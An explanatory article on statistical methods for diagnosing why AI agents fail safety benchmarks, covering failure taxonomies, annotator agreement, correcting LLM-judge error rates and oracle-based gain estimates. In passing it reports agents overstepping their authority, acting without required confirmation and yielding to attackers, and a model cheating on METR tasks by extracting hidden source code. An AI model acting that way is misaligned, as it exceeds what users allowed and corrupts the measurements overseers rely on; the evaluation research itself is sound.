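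A low score also doesn't mean that a failure mode accounts for many failures. The published percentages are consistent with 131 cases tagged with ignoring known tool problems and 392 tagged with harmful content. The average scores for the two modes are 58 points apart, but at those scores an agent fails about 115 cases of the first and about 117 of the second.

To find out what actually went wrong, someone has to examine the failed runs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* also builds its scenarios around expected risks, in 16 subcategories, but its researchers then analysed 170 unsafe runs individually. For each one they identified what triggered the failure, the earliest unsafe step, the boundary the agent crossed, and what it should have done instead. Four main causes covered 143 of the 170 runs (84%):

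| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about authority | 48 |
| Giving in to an attacker's pressure | 40 |
| Misinterpreting the context | 29 |
| Not thinking through the consequences | 26 |

In 79 runs, the agent overstepped its authority or acted without a required confirmation. In 93, it took its first unsafe step within the first two turns of a conversation that could last four. The researchers also matched the recurring patterns with a safe alternative and a possible safeguard, which most breakdowns don't include.

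The four causes are still hard to use for estimating gains. The list again mixes levels, because pressure is a source of risk while misinterpreting the context is something the agent does. The permit run could plausibly go under any of the four. "Weak reasoning about authority" is also a guess about what happened inside the model. A reader can see in the record that an agent acted without confirmation, and a developer can build a check for it, so the count of 79 may be more useful than the count of 48. The proportions also may not hold for the whole benchmark. The 170 runs cover all 12 models and all 16 subcategories, but they are only about 1.4% of the roughly 12,000 unsafe runs implied by the benchmark's average failure rate.

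### Inferring categories from scores

A statistical alternative requires no reading of transcripts at all. Exam designers have long used item response theory to infer hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers, and in 2026 several groups applied it to AI safety benchmarks. In a common version, each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model passes is

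P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a model's chance of passing is 12% with an ability of 0, 50% with an ability of 1, and 88% with an ability of 2. A program finds the abilities and the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the observed passes and failures. In the multidimensional version, a model has several abilities, and each question depends on them to different degrees.

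*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, uses the multidimensional version in two ways. The exploratory analysis derives the dimensions from the table of passes and failures alone. In the confirmatory analysis, the researchers name the dimensions in advance and test whether they are distinct. The confirmatory approach could also check hand-written categories. If models that do well on one category always do equally well on another, separate scores for the two add very little.

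In the largest study so far, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models. The researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, based on the questions that went with each. They also found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test that rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging the two kinds of test into one safety score therefore partly cancels out the differences between models on each.

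Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two factors, safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety (−0.06). In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who. A developer with a poor BBQ score might spend months on bias training when the real problem is that the model has trouble following the questions.

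This kind of analysis can therefore show which parts of a benchmark belong together and which measure something unexpected. It helps much less in choosing a fix, because its factors describe how models differ from one another, not why a particular model fails. A question that every model fails has almost no influence on the factors, because it doesn't distinguish between them. So a fault that all current models share could be the largest cause of failure and still not show up.

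Two models with the same abilities can also have different failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test of ability could not distinguish. The typical pair still gave different results on 1,052 questions, roughly a fifth of the total, so their developers would need different lists of fixes.

The factors also depend on what goes into the analysis. Both studies included HarmBench, but one found three factors and the other found two. This difference is not surprising, since Ai2 added six reasoning benchmarks. Ai2 warns that a different selection could produce different factors, and that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The developer of the office agent faces a more basic obstacle, because the method needs results from many models and the developer has only one.

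### Testing whether a category is usable

A sensible-looking list of categories can still omit common faults. Pitre and colleagues tested theirs by asking people who had not yet seen the list to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. Of the errors people described, 93.4% fitted one of the detailed categories and 98.1% fitted one of the six broad headings. This is a better test than showing people the list and asking whether anything is missing, because seeing the list influences what they notice.

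It also helps to look for the same faults in successful runs, which few evaluators do. Pitre and colleagues had a language model look for errors in 500 successful debates without knowing how they had ended. It found at least one in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were present in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones, so their presence alone is weak evidence that they caused the failures. Persisting with a wrong view of the question was present in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. (The failed debates went through a different labelling process that assumed something had gone wrong, so only large gaps like this one mean much.)

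For the office agent, this would mean checking some of the 800 safe runs for A, B and C. An agent that guesses which John to email will sometimes guess right, so A could appear in a few safe runs and still cause unsafe ones. But if A appeared in 55% of safe runs and 55% of unsafe ones, the developer should doubt that fixing it would gain anything like 5 to 11 points.

A category that hardly ever appears in successful runs may merely restate the failure. Pitre and colleagues found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of failed debates, but a group that starts with a mistake and ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. On paper, eliminating this category would fix nearly every failed debate, but it wouldn't show the developer what to change. To predict one of these errors during a debate, the researchers had to rewrite its definition, because the original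 referred to the correct final answer. A good rule is that a labeller should be able to recognise the fault without knowing how the run ended.

Labellers also have to agree on which category a failure belongs to, and some categories are too similar for that. In *ATBench*, human annotators agreed on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time. Merging two similar categories loses little information if the same change would fix both. If they need different changes, it is better to keep them separate and improve the definitions.

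Possible fixes are a good guide to how fine the categories should be. Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that better system design might reduce, and gave less attention to general limits of language models, such as making things up. Zhang and colleagues separate cases where the agent lacks information only the user can supply from cases where it could have found the missing information with a tool. The office agent's category A covers both. Splitting it would make sense if the developer planned to teach the agent to ask more questions, because that would help little in runs where the agent should have looked something up.

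However, each split leaves fewer runs in a category. Pitre and colleagues checked whether each of their categories covered at least 5% of the failed debates, and 71% did. For the office agent, 5% of the unsafe runs is 10 runs, so fixing a category of that size could gain at most one point. The category may still belong on the list if those 10 runs include the most serious failures.

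## Labelling failed runs and allowing for error

Once the categories are defined, a person or a judge has to decide which ones are present in each unsafe run. Both sometimes mislabel runs, and the office agent's counts don't allow for this. Even with perfect labels, a fresh set of 1,000 runs would give somewhat different counts. Either kind of error can change which category comes first.

### One label or several

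An annotator can mark every category present in a run or choose one primary label. Primary labels are convenient because the shares add up to 100%, but annotators must then choose between categories when a run has two faults, and the rule they use can change which category is largest. The office agent's categories are A (acting without necessary information), B (trusting a tool's output unchecked) and C (breaking a stated constraint). If annotators choose A over B and B over C, the 200 unsafe runs are labelled 110 A, 60 B and 30 C. Reversing that order gives 50 A, 80 B and 70 C. Category A drops from first place to last, even though the annotators agree about what happened in every run.

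Choosing the most central label, as *ATBench* does, is more sensible than following a fixed order but leaves more to personal judgement. Marking every category that applies avoids having to choose but takes more work. An annotator who finds one convincing fault may also stop looking for others, so the form should require a yes or no for each category.

### Agreement between annotators

At least two people should label each run, or a good-sized sample of runs, without seeing each other's labels. They then discuss their disagreements or pass them to a third person to settle, which is called adjudication. Agreement figures should come from the labels they gave before the discussion.

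Annotators should also work without seeing a suggested label. In the audit of *ATBench*, two reviewers checked the existing labels on each run and a third settled disputes. They changed 165 labels: 67 for failure mode (13% of the failure-mode labels), 64 for risk source and 34 for harm. But when three other people labelled 50 unsafe runs from scratch, their choice of failure mode differed from the audited one 33% of the time, compared with 15% for source and harm. Some of the gap arises because a label can be defensible without being an annotator's first choice. The rest may arise because people tend to accept a plausible label that is already there.

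Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people check the 200 unsafe runs for C. Both see it in 50 runs, only the first in 20, only the second in 10, and neither in 120. They agree on 170 runs, or 85%. But the first says yes 35% of the time and the second 30%, so random answers at those rates would agree on 56% of runs (0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.70). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

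κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If each person marks a category in 10 of the 200 runs and only 2 of those runs are the same, they agree on 92% of runs because both answer no for nearly all of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It takes the share of annotator pairs who agree on each run (one in three if two say yes and one says no) and averages this over all runs. It estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers, so different people can label different runs. An evaluator should calculate either statistic separately for each category, since a good average can hide a category that annotators apply inconsistently. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels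 are right, because annotators can share a misunderstanding.

### How well judges name the cause

*ATBench* tested 17 models as judges of its 1,000 runs. GPT-5.4 was the best at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, with an F1 score of 76.7%. F1 combines precision (68.5% of the runs it called unsafe were unsafe) and recall (it caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs). A rule that called every run unsafe would score 66.4%, only 10.3 points lower.

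GPT-5.4 did much worse at naming the cause. It matched the audited label for risk source in 33.6% of unsafe runs, for harm in 30.2%, and for failure mode in 13.5%. Random guessing among the 14 failure modes would be right 7% of the time. The best score for failure mode was only 16.5%, from a small model in the AgentDoG series trained for this kind of diagnosis.

The labelling mistakes also followed a pattern. In one run, the agent's fault was choosing a malicious tool. Four judges called the run unsafe, but none named that fault, and they tended to choose broader categories such as acting without confirmation. A developer relying on these labels would overestimate how often the agent acts without confirmation and might never learn that it chose a malicious tool.

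The judge that Cemri and colleagues used to apply MAST, their list of 14 failure modes, seems far more accurate. It was OpenAI's o1, an older model than GPT-5.4. It found 77% of the faults that human experts had marked, 83% of the labels it gave were correct, and its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77.

Some of the difference comes from the scoring. The MAST judge answers yes or no for each failure mode, and most of the right answers are no. *ATBench* accepts only the one primary label, so a judge that names a real but secondary fault gets no credit. The results become roughly comparable if each *ATBench* run counts as 14 yes-or-no decisions:

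| Failure-mode labels | Judge's accuracy | Judge's kappa | People's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATBench* (GPT-5.4) | 88% | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| MAST (o1) | 94% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The accuracies are close, which mainly shows how little accuracy means when most answers are no. The kappas are still far apart.

One likely reason is that people also find the *ATBench* failure modes harder to tell apart. Another is that the MAST judge saw examples labelled by experts, and without them its kappa fell to 0.58, whereas the *ATBench* prompt gives only a list of categories. A third is that many MAST faults, such as repeating a step, are visible in the text, while the source of the risk in *ATBench* is often hidden several turns before the harm. Measuring how much each reason matters would require testing the same judge on both sets.

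The MAST figures are also uncertain, because only 21 records in the collection have labels from three experts. If the published scores pool all the yes-or-no decisions, those records contain about 46 faults, so the true recall could easily be anywhere from 63% to 87%, rather than the measured 77%. A developer who wants to use a judge should test it with their own categories on more than 21 of their own agent's runs.

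### Labelling the step where a run went wrong

Some breakdowns also record the step at which a run went wrong, so that the developer knows which component to change. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a data set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure by finding the earliest "decisive error", a step where correcting the action would have led to success. The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

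Some of the supposedly wrong answers may have been reasonable. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, a study of debugging by intervention, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the blame. One agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step at all. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

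Uncertain labels can change which judge looks better. On the 15 clear cases, GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. On the 14 uncertain ones, GPT-5 scored 7% and GPT-4o 24%. Over all 29, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, at 34% to 31%. The samples are tiny, but it makes sense to compare judges on the clear cases first.

A judge can also score well without reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failed runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with impossible airline requests. On three of their five sets of runs, blaming the last step every time was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Their own method, which uses the model's internal activity, was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time on the same sets.

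The last-step rule works because of how the labels were made. Most of these agents failed by giving up, so no single step ruined the run. By convention, the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. When Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replaying them, only 66 (11%) had a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. On failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

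The shortcut is much weaker on other tests. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rule based on position alone gets 12% and 16%. Some published methods clearly beat it, but others don't, including one that scored 15.1% where always naming the first step gets 15.9%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule. For category labels, it makes sense to report how far a method beats always naming the most common category.

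### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct the judge's counts without finding the individual mistakes. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share it flags among runs with the fault, and its specificity, which is the share it leaves unflagged among runs without the fault.

Category A is present in 110 of the office agent's 200 unsafe runs. A judge with the MAST judge's sensitivity of 0.77 would flag about 85 of them. If its specificity is 0.95, it would also wrongly flag 4 or 5 of the other 90 runs. That makes 89 flagged runs, a share of 44.5% when the true share is 55%. In general:

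observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For category A this is (0.445 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.395 / 0.72, or about 55%, which recovers the 110 runs. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges.

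*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge's uncorrected counts can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, the judge undercounts any category present in more than about 18% of runs and overcounts rarer ones. A fault in 10 of the 200 runs would get about 17 flags, most of them false. Uncorrected counts therefore understate the difference in frequency between common and rare faults.

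The corrected share is still an estimate, because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. If people had measured those rates on 50 runs with the fault and 50 without, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use would give a 95% interval of about 41% to 68% for category A. An interval around the uncorrected 44.5% would be narrower, from 38% to 51%, but would not contain the true value.

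With only 200 unsafe runs, the judge may not be worth using. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen runs and ignored the judge, their estimate would be accurate to within about 10 points, compared with almost 14 for the corrected judge. A judge is worth using when there are thousands of runs to label, but only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited runs, a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% to give a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

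The formula also corrects only the total. It can't be used to identify the 25 runs with A that the judge missed, or to determine whether they also contained B, but estimating the gain from a fix requires the whole table of overlaps. If the judge made independent errors at these rates on all three categories, it would label about 44 runs as A only. That is close to the true count of 50, but about 10 of the 44 would contain another fault or lack A.

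### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. A judge that flags runs at random has a J of zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. A one-point error in the observed share becomes 1.4 points in the corrected share when J is 0.72, and 10 points when J is 0.1.

Correcting a judge's scores with error rates borrowed from another system can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (J of 0.09) than Qwen (0.38). Using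 separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points for the difference.

The same thing could happen when a developer compares an agent before and after a fix. If the new version describes its actions differently, the judge may miss more of its faults, and the old error rates would make the fix look better than it was, so people need to label some runs from each version. Error rates also differ between categories. A and B are equally common in the office agent's failures, but if the judge's sensitivity were 0.77 for A and 0.60 for B, it would flag 89 runs for A and about 71 for B.

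When a fault is rare, the corrected count depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If a judge flags 15 of 200 runs, the corrected count is 7 with a specificity of 0.95 and 12 with a specificity of 0.97. With a specificity of 0.90 it is negative, because the judge would be expected to raise more than 15 false alarms. An evaluator who has only guessed the specificity shouldn't report a corrected figure for a fault this rare.

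At the extreme, the judge flags nothing, as happened in one test of customer-transaction agents described in *Catching One in Five* (2026). That judge had a recall of only about 0.2, so its count of zero shows very little about the true rate. If it had flagged one case in ten, the true rate could have been between 29% and 56%, although the paper treats that range as a rough illustration.

### Combining a few human labels with many from a judge

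Newer methods, of which prediction-powered inference is the best known, start from the human labels and use the judge to improve the estimate. Suppose people read 50 randomly chosen unsafe runs and find A in 27 of them (54%). The judge flags A in 21 of the same 50 (42%) and in 68 of the other 150 (45.3%). The judge's rate is 3.3 points higher in the runs that nobody read, so the estimate becomes 54% + 3.3 points = 57.3%. The judge's tendency to miss faults largely cancels out because it affects both groups of runs.

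A refinement called PPI++ gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. If the judge is useless, PPI++ uses only the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen formula fails. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, so it doesn't fully correct for a bad judge.

These methods need the human-labelled runs to be typical of the rest. They may not be when a fault is rare, because an evaluator may deliberately pick extra examples of it to measure the judge's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased with such a sample, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the judge makes errors at the same rates on it as on the other runs. PPI++ is therefore suited to random samples, but the Rogan–Gladen formula is the better choice when the sample is enriched with faults.

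*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method uses human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate, then searches for the best fit within those ranges. This prevents a few odd labels from producing an absurd error rate, but it adds bias if the true rate lies outside its range. Average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all runs alike. A version that handles the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately cut it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

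### Sampling error and unstable rankings

Even perfect labels describe only the runs that happened to be in the test. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for shares. For a share *p* of *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The office agent has 50 unsafe runs with A alone. These make up 25% of the 200 unsafe runs (interval 19.5% to 31.4%) and 5% of all 1,000 runs (interval 3.8% to 6.5%). So while an ideal fix for A was certain to gain 5 points on this test, the certain gain could be less than 4 points on another set of similar cases.

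This assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If the 1,000 runs were 100 tasks attempted ten times each, attempts at the same task would tend to fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard adjustment that divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. Reports should also state what they count. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times, so the rate per answer is unknown.

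An evaluator can use the bootstrap to check how secure a ranking of categories is, which intervals for single categories don't show. A program draws 200 runs at random from the 200 unsafe ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then ranks the categories in the new set and repeats this several thousand times.

For the office agent, C has the smallest share in more than 99% of these resamples. A and B, which are tied in the original data, each lead in about 48%. If the ranking instead uses only runs with a single fault, which determine the gain a developer can count on, A leads B in about 84% of resamples, and the full order of A, B, C appears in only about 70%. A developer could reasonably start with B if it were much easier to fix.

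The bootstrap can also include the other sources of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar. The researchers resampled whole papers because points about the same paper are related. In each of 10,000 rounds, they also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, based on the 164 pairs that people had checked, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. Someone evaluating agents could do the same, resampling tasks instead of papers.

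### Faults that never appeared

The bootstrap can't show how common a fault might be if it is absent from the data, because it only resamples runs already collected. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for missing categories, a fault that never appears in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%. Removing it would raise the safety score by at most 0.3 points, but that rate would be far too high for a fault that wipes a company's accounts.

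Kaur calculates how likely a test is to miss a rare harm. A fault with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of never appearing in 520 trials, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set. Over the office agent's 1,000 runs, the chance is 37%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 trials for a fault with a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Existing benchmarks can therefore give good evidence about common faults, but those in Kaur's review are far too small for the rarest ones.

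These figures assume that someone would recognise the fault whenever it occurred. If a judge flags none of 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if the judge's sensitivity is 0.77, or 1.5% if it is 0.2.

Searching for a fault can be much more efficient than adding ordinary test cases. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team is as informative as about 4,400 test prompts that produce no harm, for deciding whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because each attempt builds on the last. The 90% figure has to come from a test on a system known to have the fault, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report it.

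## Recomputing the score with one category removed

With labelled runs in hand, an evaluator can estimate what an ideal fix would gain without touching the agent. The evaluator changes the recorded results to what they would have been if one category had never occurred, calculates the score again, and subtracts the original:

category gain = score after the correction − original score

The rule for making the correction is called an oracle. Suppose for now that each of the office agent's 200 unsafe runs had exactly one fault: 110 with A (acting without necessary information), 60 with B (trusting a tool's output unchecked) and 30 with C (breaking a stated constraint). The oracle for A marks its 110 runs safe, which raises the score to 910 out of 1,000, or 91%, a gain of 11 points. Correcting B gains 6 points and correcting C gains 3, so the three gains add up to the 20 missing points. Multiplying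 each category's share of the unsafe runs by 20 gives the same results, so in this case recomputing the score provides no more information than counting the runs in each category.

Share and gain agree here because each failed run has one fault and the score is a simple proportion of runs. The real office agent doesn't meet the first condition, since 80 of its unsafe runs have two or three faults. Many published breakdowns don't meet it either. *OR-License* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation projects, counts error events, and 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's error events were mistakes about fixed constraints. The paper warns against reading such profiles as an additive breakdown of a model's probability of failing. The second condition fails whenever the metric is more complicated than a pass rate, and the method came about because of such metrics.

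### From counting errors to removing them

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a photograph and labels each one with a name and a confidence score. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right name and its overlap with a real object's box is at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To score the detector, an evaluator goes through the detections from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100.

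*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorted the most confident false detections into four types: a badly placed box, confusion with a similar object, confusion with a dissimilar object, and background mistaken for an object. For vehicles, background accounted for nearly a quarter of these mistakes in both detectors examined. The paper also calculated how much average precision (AP) would rise without each type, and removing every background mistake would have added only about 4 points.

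The analysis code for COCO, a large set of labelled photographs, adopted this idea. In *Source code for easycv.core.evaluation.custom_cocotools.cocoeval*, Dollar and Lin credit Hoiem and colleagues as their inspiration. Their program removes the error types one by one, without restoring those already removed, and draws a higher precision-recall curve after each removal. It does this for 80 kinds of object, 12 broader groups and the whole set, each at four ranges of object size, producing 372 plots.

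Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, replaced the plots with one number per error type. They start from the original results every time, apply a single oracle, and record the gain:

ΔAP = AP with the oracle − original AP

Their six types cover every way a detector can lose points, so applying all six oracles together brings the score to 100.

| Error type | What went wrong | What the oracle does |
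|---|---|---|
| Classification | Box in the right place, wrong name | Corrects the name |
| Localisation | Right name, overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | Moves the box to the right place |
| Both | Wrong name, overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | Deletes the detection |
| Duplicate | A more confident detection already matched the object | Deletes the detection |
| Background | Overlap of 0.1 or less with any object | Deletes the detection |
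| Missed object | No detection, and no classification or localisation error to explain it | Removes the object from the number to be found |

### Why the last error removed looks the largest

If we remove errors in sequence, the gain from removing each type depends on the order. Suppose a detector makes ten detections, of which five are correct, three have the wrong name and two are background, so precision is 50%. Deleting the three misnamed detections leaves 5 correct out of 7 (71.4%), and deleting the two background detections instead leaves 5 out of 8 (62.5%). Deleting all five brings precision to 100%, so deleting the misnamed detections adds 21.4 points if done first and 37.5 points if done second.

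| Method | Credit to wrong names (3 errors) | Credit to background (2 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Each removed alone | 21.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Names first, then background | 21.4 points | 28.6 points |
| Background first, then names | 37.5 points | 12.5 points |

In the middle row, fixing two background errors gains more than fixing three wrong names, only because the background errors were fixed last. Wrong detections count in the denominator of precision, so removing one raises precision more when few others remain. Order also affects AP through recall, because correcting missed or misplaced objects raises recall, and later improvements in precision can then add more area under the precision-recall curve.

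The COCO program removes background errors second to last. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the places of background and classification errors in that order for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, the gain credited to background errors became much smaller, though the detections were the same. They think the original order explains why Borji and Iranmanesh had concluded that background errors mattered far more than any others.

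They also give a practical reason for removing each type alone. No developer eliminates all localisation errors before starting on classification, so a gain measured from that point describes a situation nobody will be in. This argument is convincing for someone choosing what to work on next, but less so for someone planning a year of fixes, who needs to know what several would gain together.

When each type of error is removed alone, the gains no longer add up to the gap between the original score and a perfect 100. *TIDE* also divides errors more simply into false detections and missed objects. On one test, Mask R-CNN scored 58.1. Removing only false detections gained 15.9 points, and removing only missed objects gained 17.8. Adding both gains to the original score gives 91.8, and the remaining 8.2 points appear only when both kinds of error are removed together. Jia, Yang and colleagues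 (2022) accept the same mismatch in *TIVE*, which extends the method to video.

They also split localisation errors into badly drawn outlines and losing track of an object between frames. For a system called VISOLO, perfect outlines would gain 2.7 points and perfect tracking 9.0. For SeqFormer, perfect outlines would gain 7.7 points and perfect tracking 4.0. A single localisation figure would not have shown that their main weaknesses differ. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) applies *TIDE* to newer detectors, including YOLOv9.

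Calculating the possible gains before and after a change can also reveal side effects. Bolya and colleagues examined a modification meant to make Mask R-CNN prefer well-placed outlines. It raised the model's score by only 0.2 points. Localisation improved as intended, and the possible gain from perfecting it fell from 9.3 to 7.8. But the possible gains from fixing classification, background and missed objects all rose, which cancelled most of the benefit.

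### Correcting an error or deleting it

Moving a misplaced box to the right location turns a wrong detection into a right one, while deleting it only removes the wrong one. Hoiem and colleagues tried both fixes for localisation errors, and correcting the boxes raised the score more than deleting them. *TIDE* corrects errors where it can, but it deletes a box that has both the wrong label and the wrong location, because nobody can tell which object the box was meant to match.

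The same choice exists for a plain safety score. Marking the office agent's 110 A runs safe gives 91%, a gain of 11 points. Deleting them leaves 800 safe runs out of 890, or 89.9%, a gain of 9.9 points. The gain from deleting runs equals the gain from correcting them multiplied by the score after deletion, so the two methods nearly agree when few other failures remain and differ more as that number grows. Deletion measures something slightly different, the agent's score on the cases where it didn't commit A. Correction fits the definition of an ideal fix better because it keeps the test cases the same.

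With a more sensitive metric, the result can depend mostly on how the removed category is scored. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. Discarding them left no data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. An oracle for "cheating" would have the same difficulty, because nobody knows how many of those tasks the model would have solved honestly.

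Bolya and colleagues found missed objects the hardest error to correct for. The obvious oracle adds the missing detection, but it must also invent a confidence for it, because AP depends on confidence. Full confidence made missed objects look too important, while the lowest confidence in the list made them look unimportant for detectors that output many low-confidence guesses. Using the average confidence, or one picked at random from the real detections, skewed the results in the same way. They instead removed missed objects from the number to be found, which amounts to assuming that the detector would do as well on those objects as on the rest.

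An oracle for a language model can also correct more than the error it is named for. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers tried to separate noticing an error from knowing how to correct it. They told models whether their first answer to each question was right, without revealing the correct answer, and let them revise it. Accuracy rose, but much of the gain came from the models leaving right answers alone, which they did 97% to 99.9% of the time. To measure only how well a model repairs its mistakes, an evaluator should look separately at the questions it first got wrong.

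An oracle may also remove the labelled errors without improving the result. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) gave models written corrections of errors that a judge had found in their reasoning. In one set of translations, the corrections resolved 83 of 101 errors, but the COMET score, an automatic measure of translation quality that usually runs from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.01. Either most of the errors did no harm, or COMET is bad at detecting the harm they did. A developer would want to know which before abandoning the fix.

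### Replacing a component with a person

Recorded results are sometimes not enough to work out what a correction would have changed. If a system works in stages, evaluators can replace one stage's output with correct output and rerun the later stages.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to correct the intermediate outputs of a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A visual detector listed words describing the photograph, a language model turned the words into up to 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picked the best. After workers corrected the output of one stage, the remaining stages ran on the corrected version, and other workers rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

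| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

The reranker offered a 50% larger gain than the visual detector, which the designers had expected to be the best stage to improve. Some corrections made captions worse. In one case, workers deleted a nonexistent computer from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, so the new caption described a person. Across all the images, correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Relabelling recorded failures as successes could not have revealed this, because that method assumes that no correction makes a caption worse.

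The workers correcting the language model's captions did not see the photographs, because the language model had no access to them either. It is a good rule to give any human replacement only the information the component had. Someone with more information will fix mistakes that even a better component would make, which inflates the estimated gain. The full experiment cost $1,850, including $900 for the language model corrections, which produced little gain.

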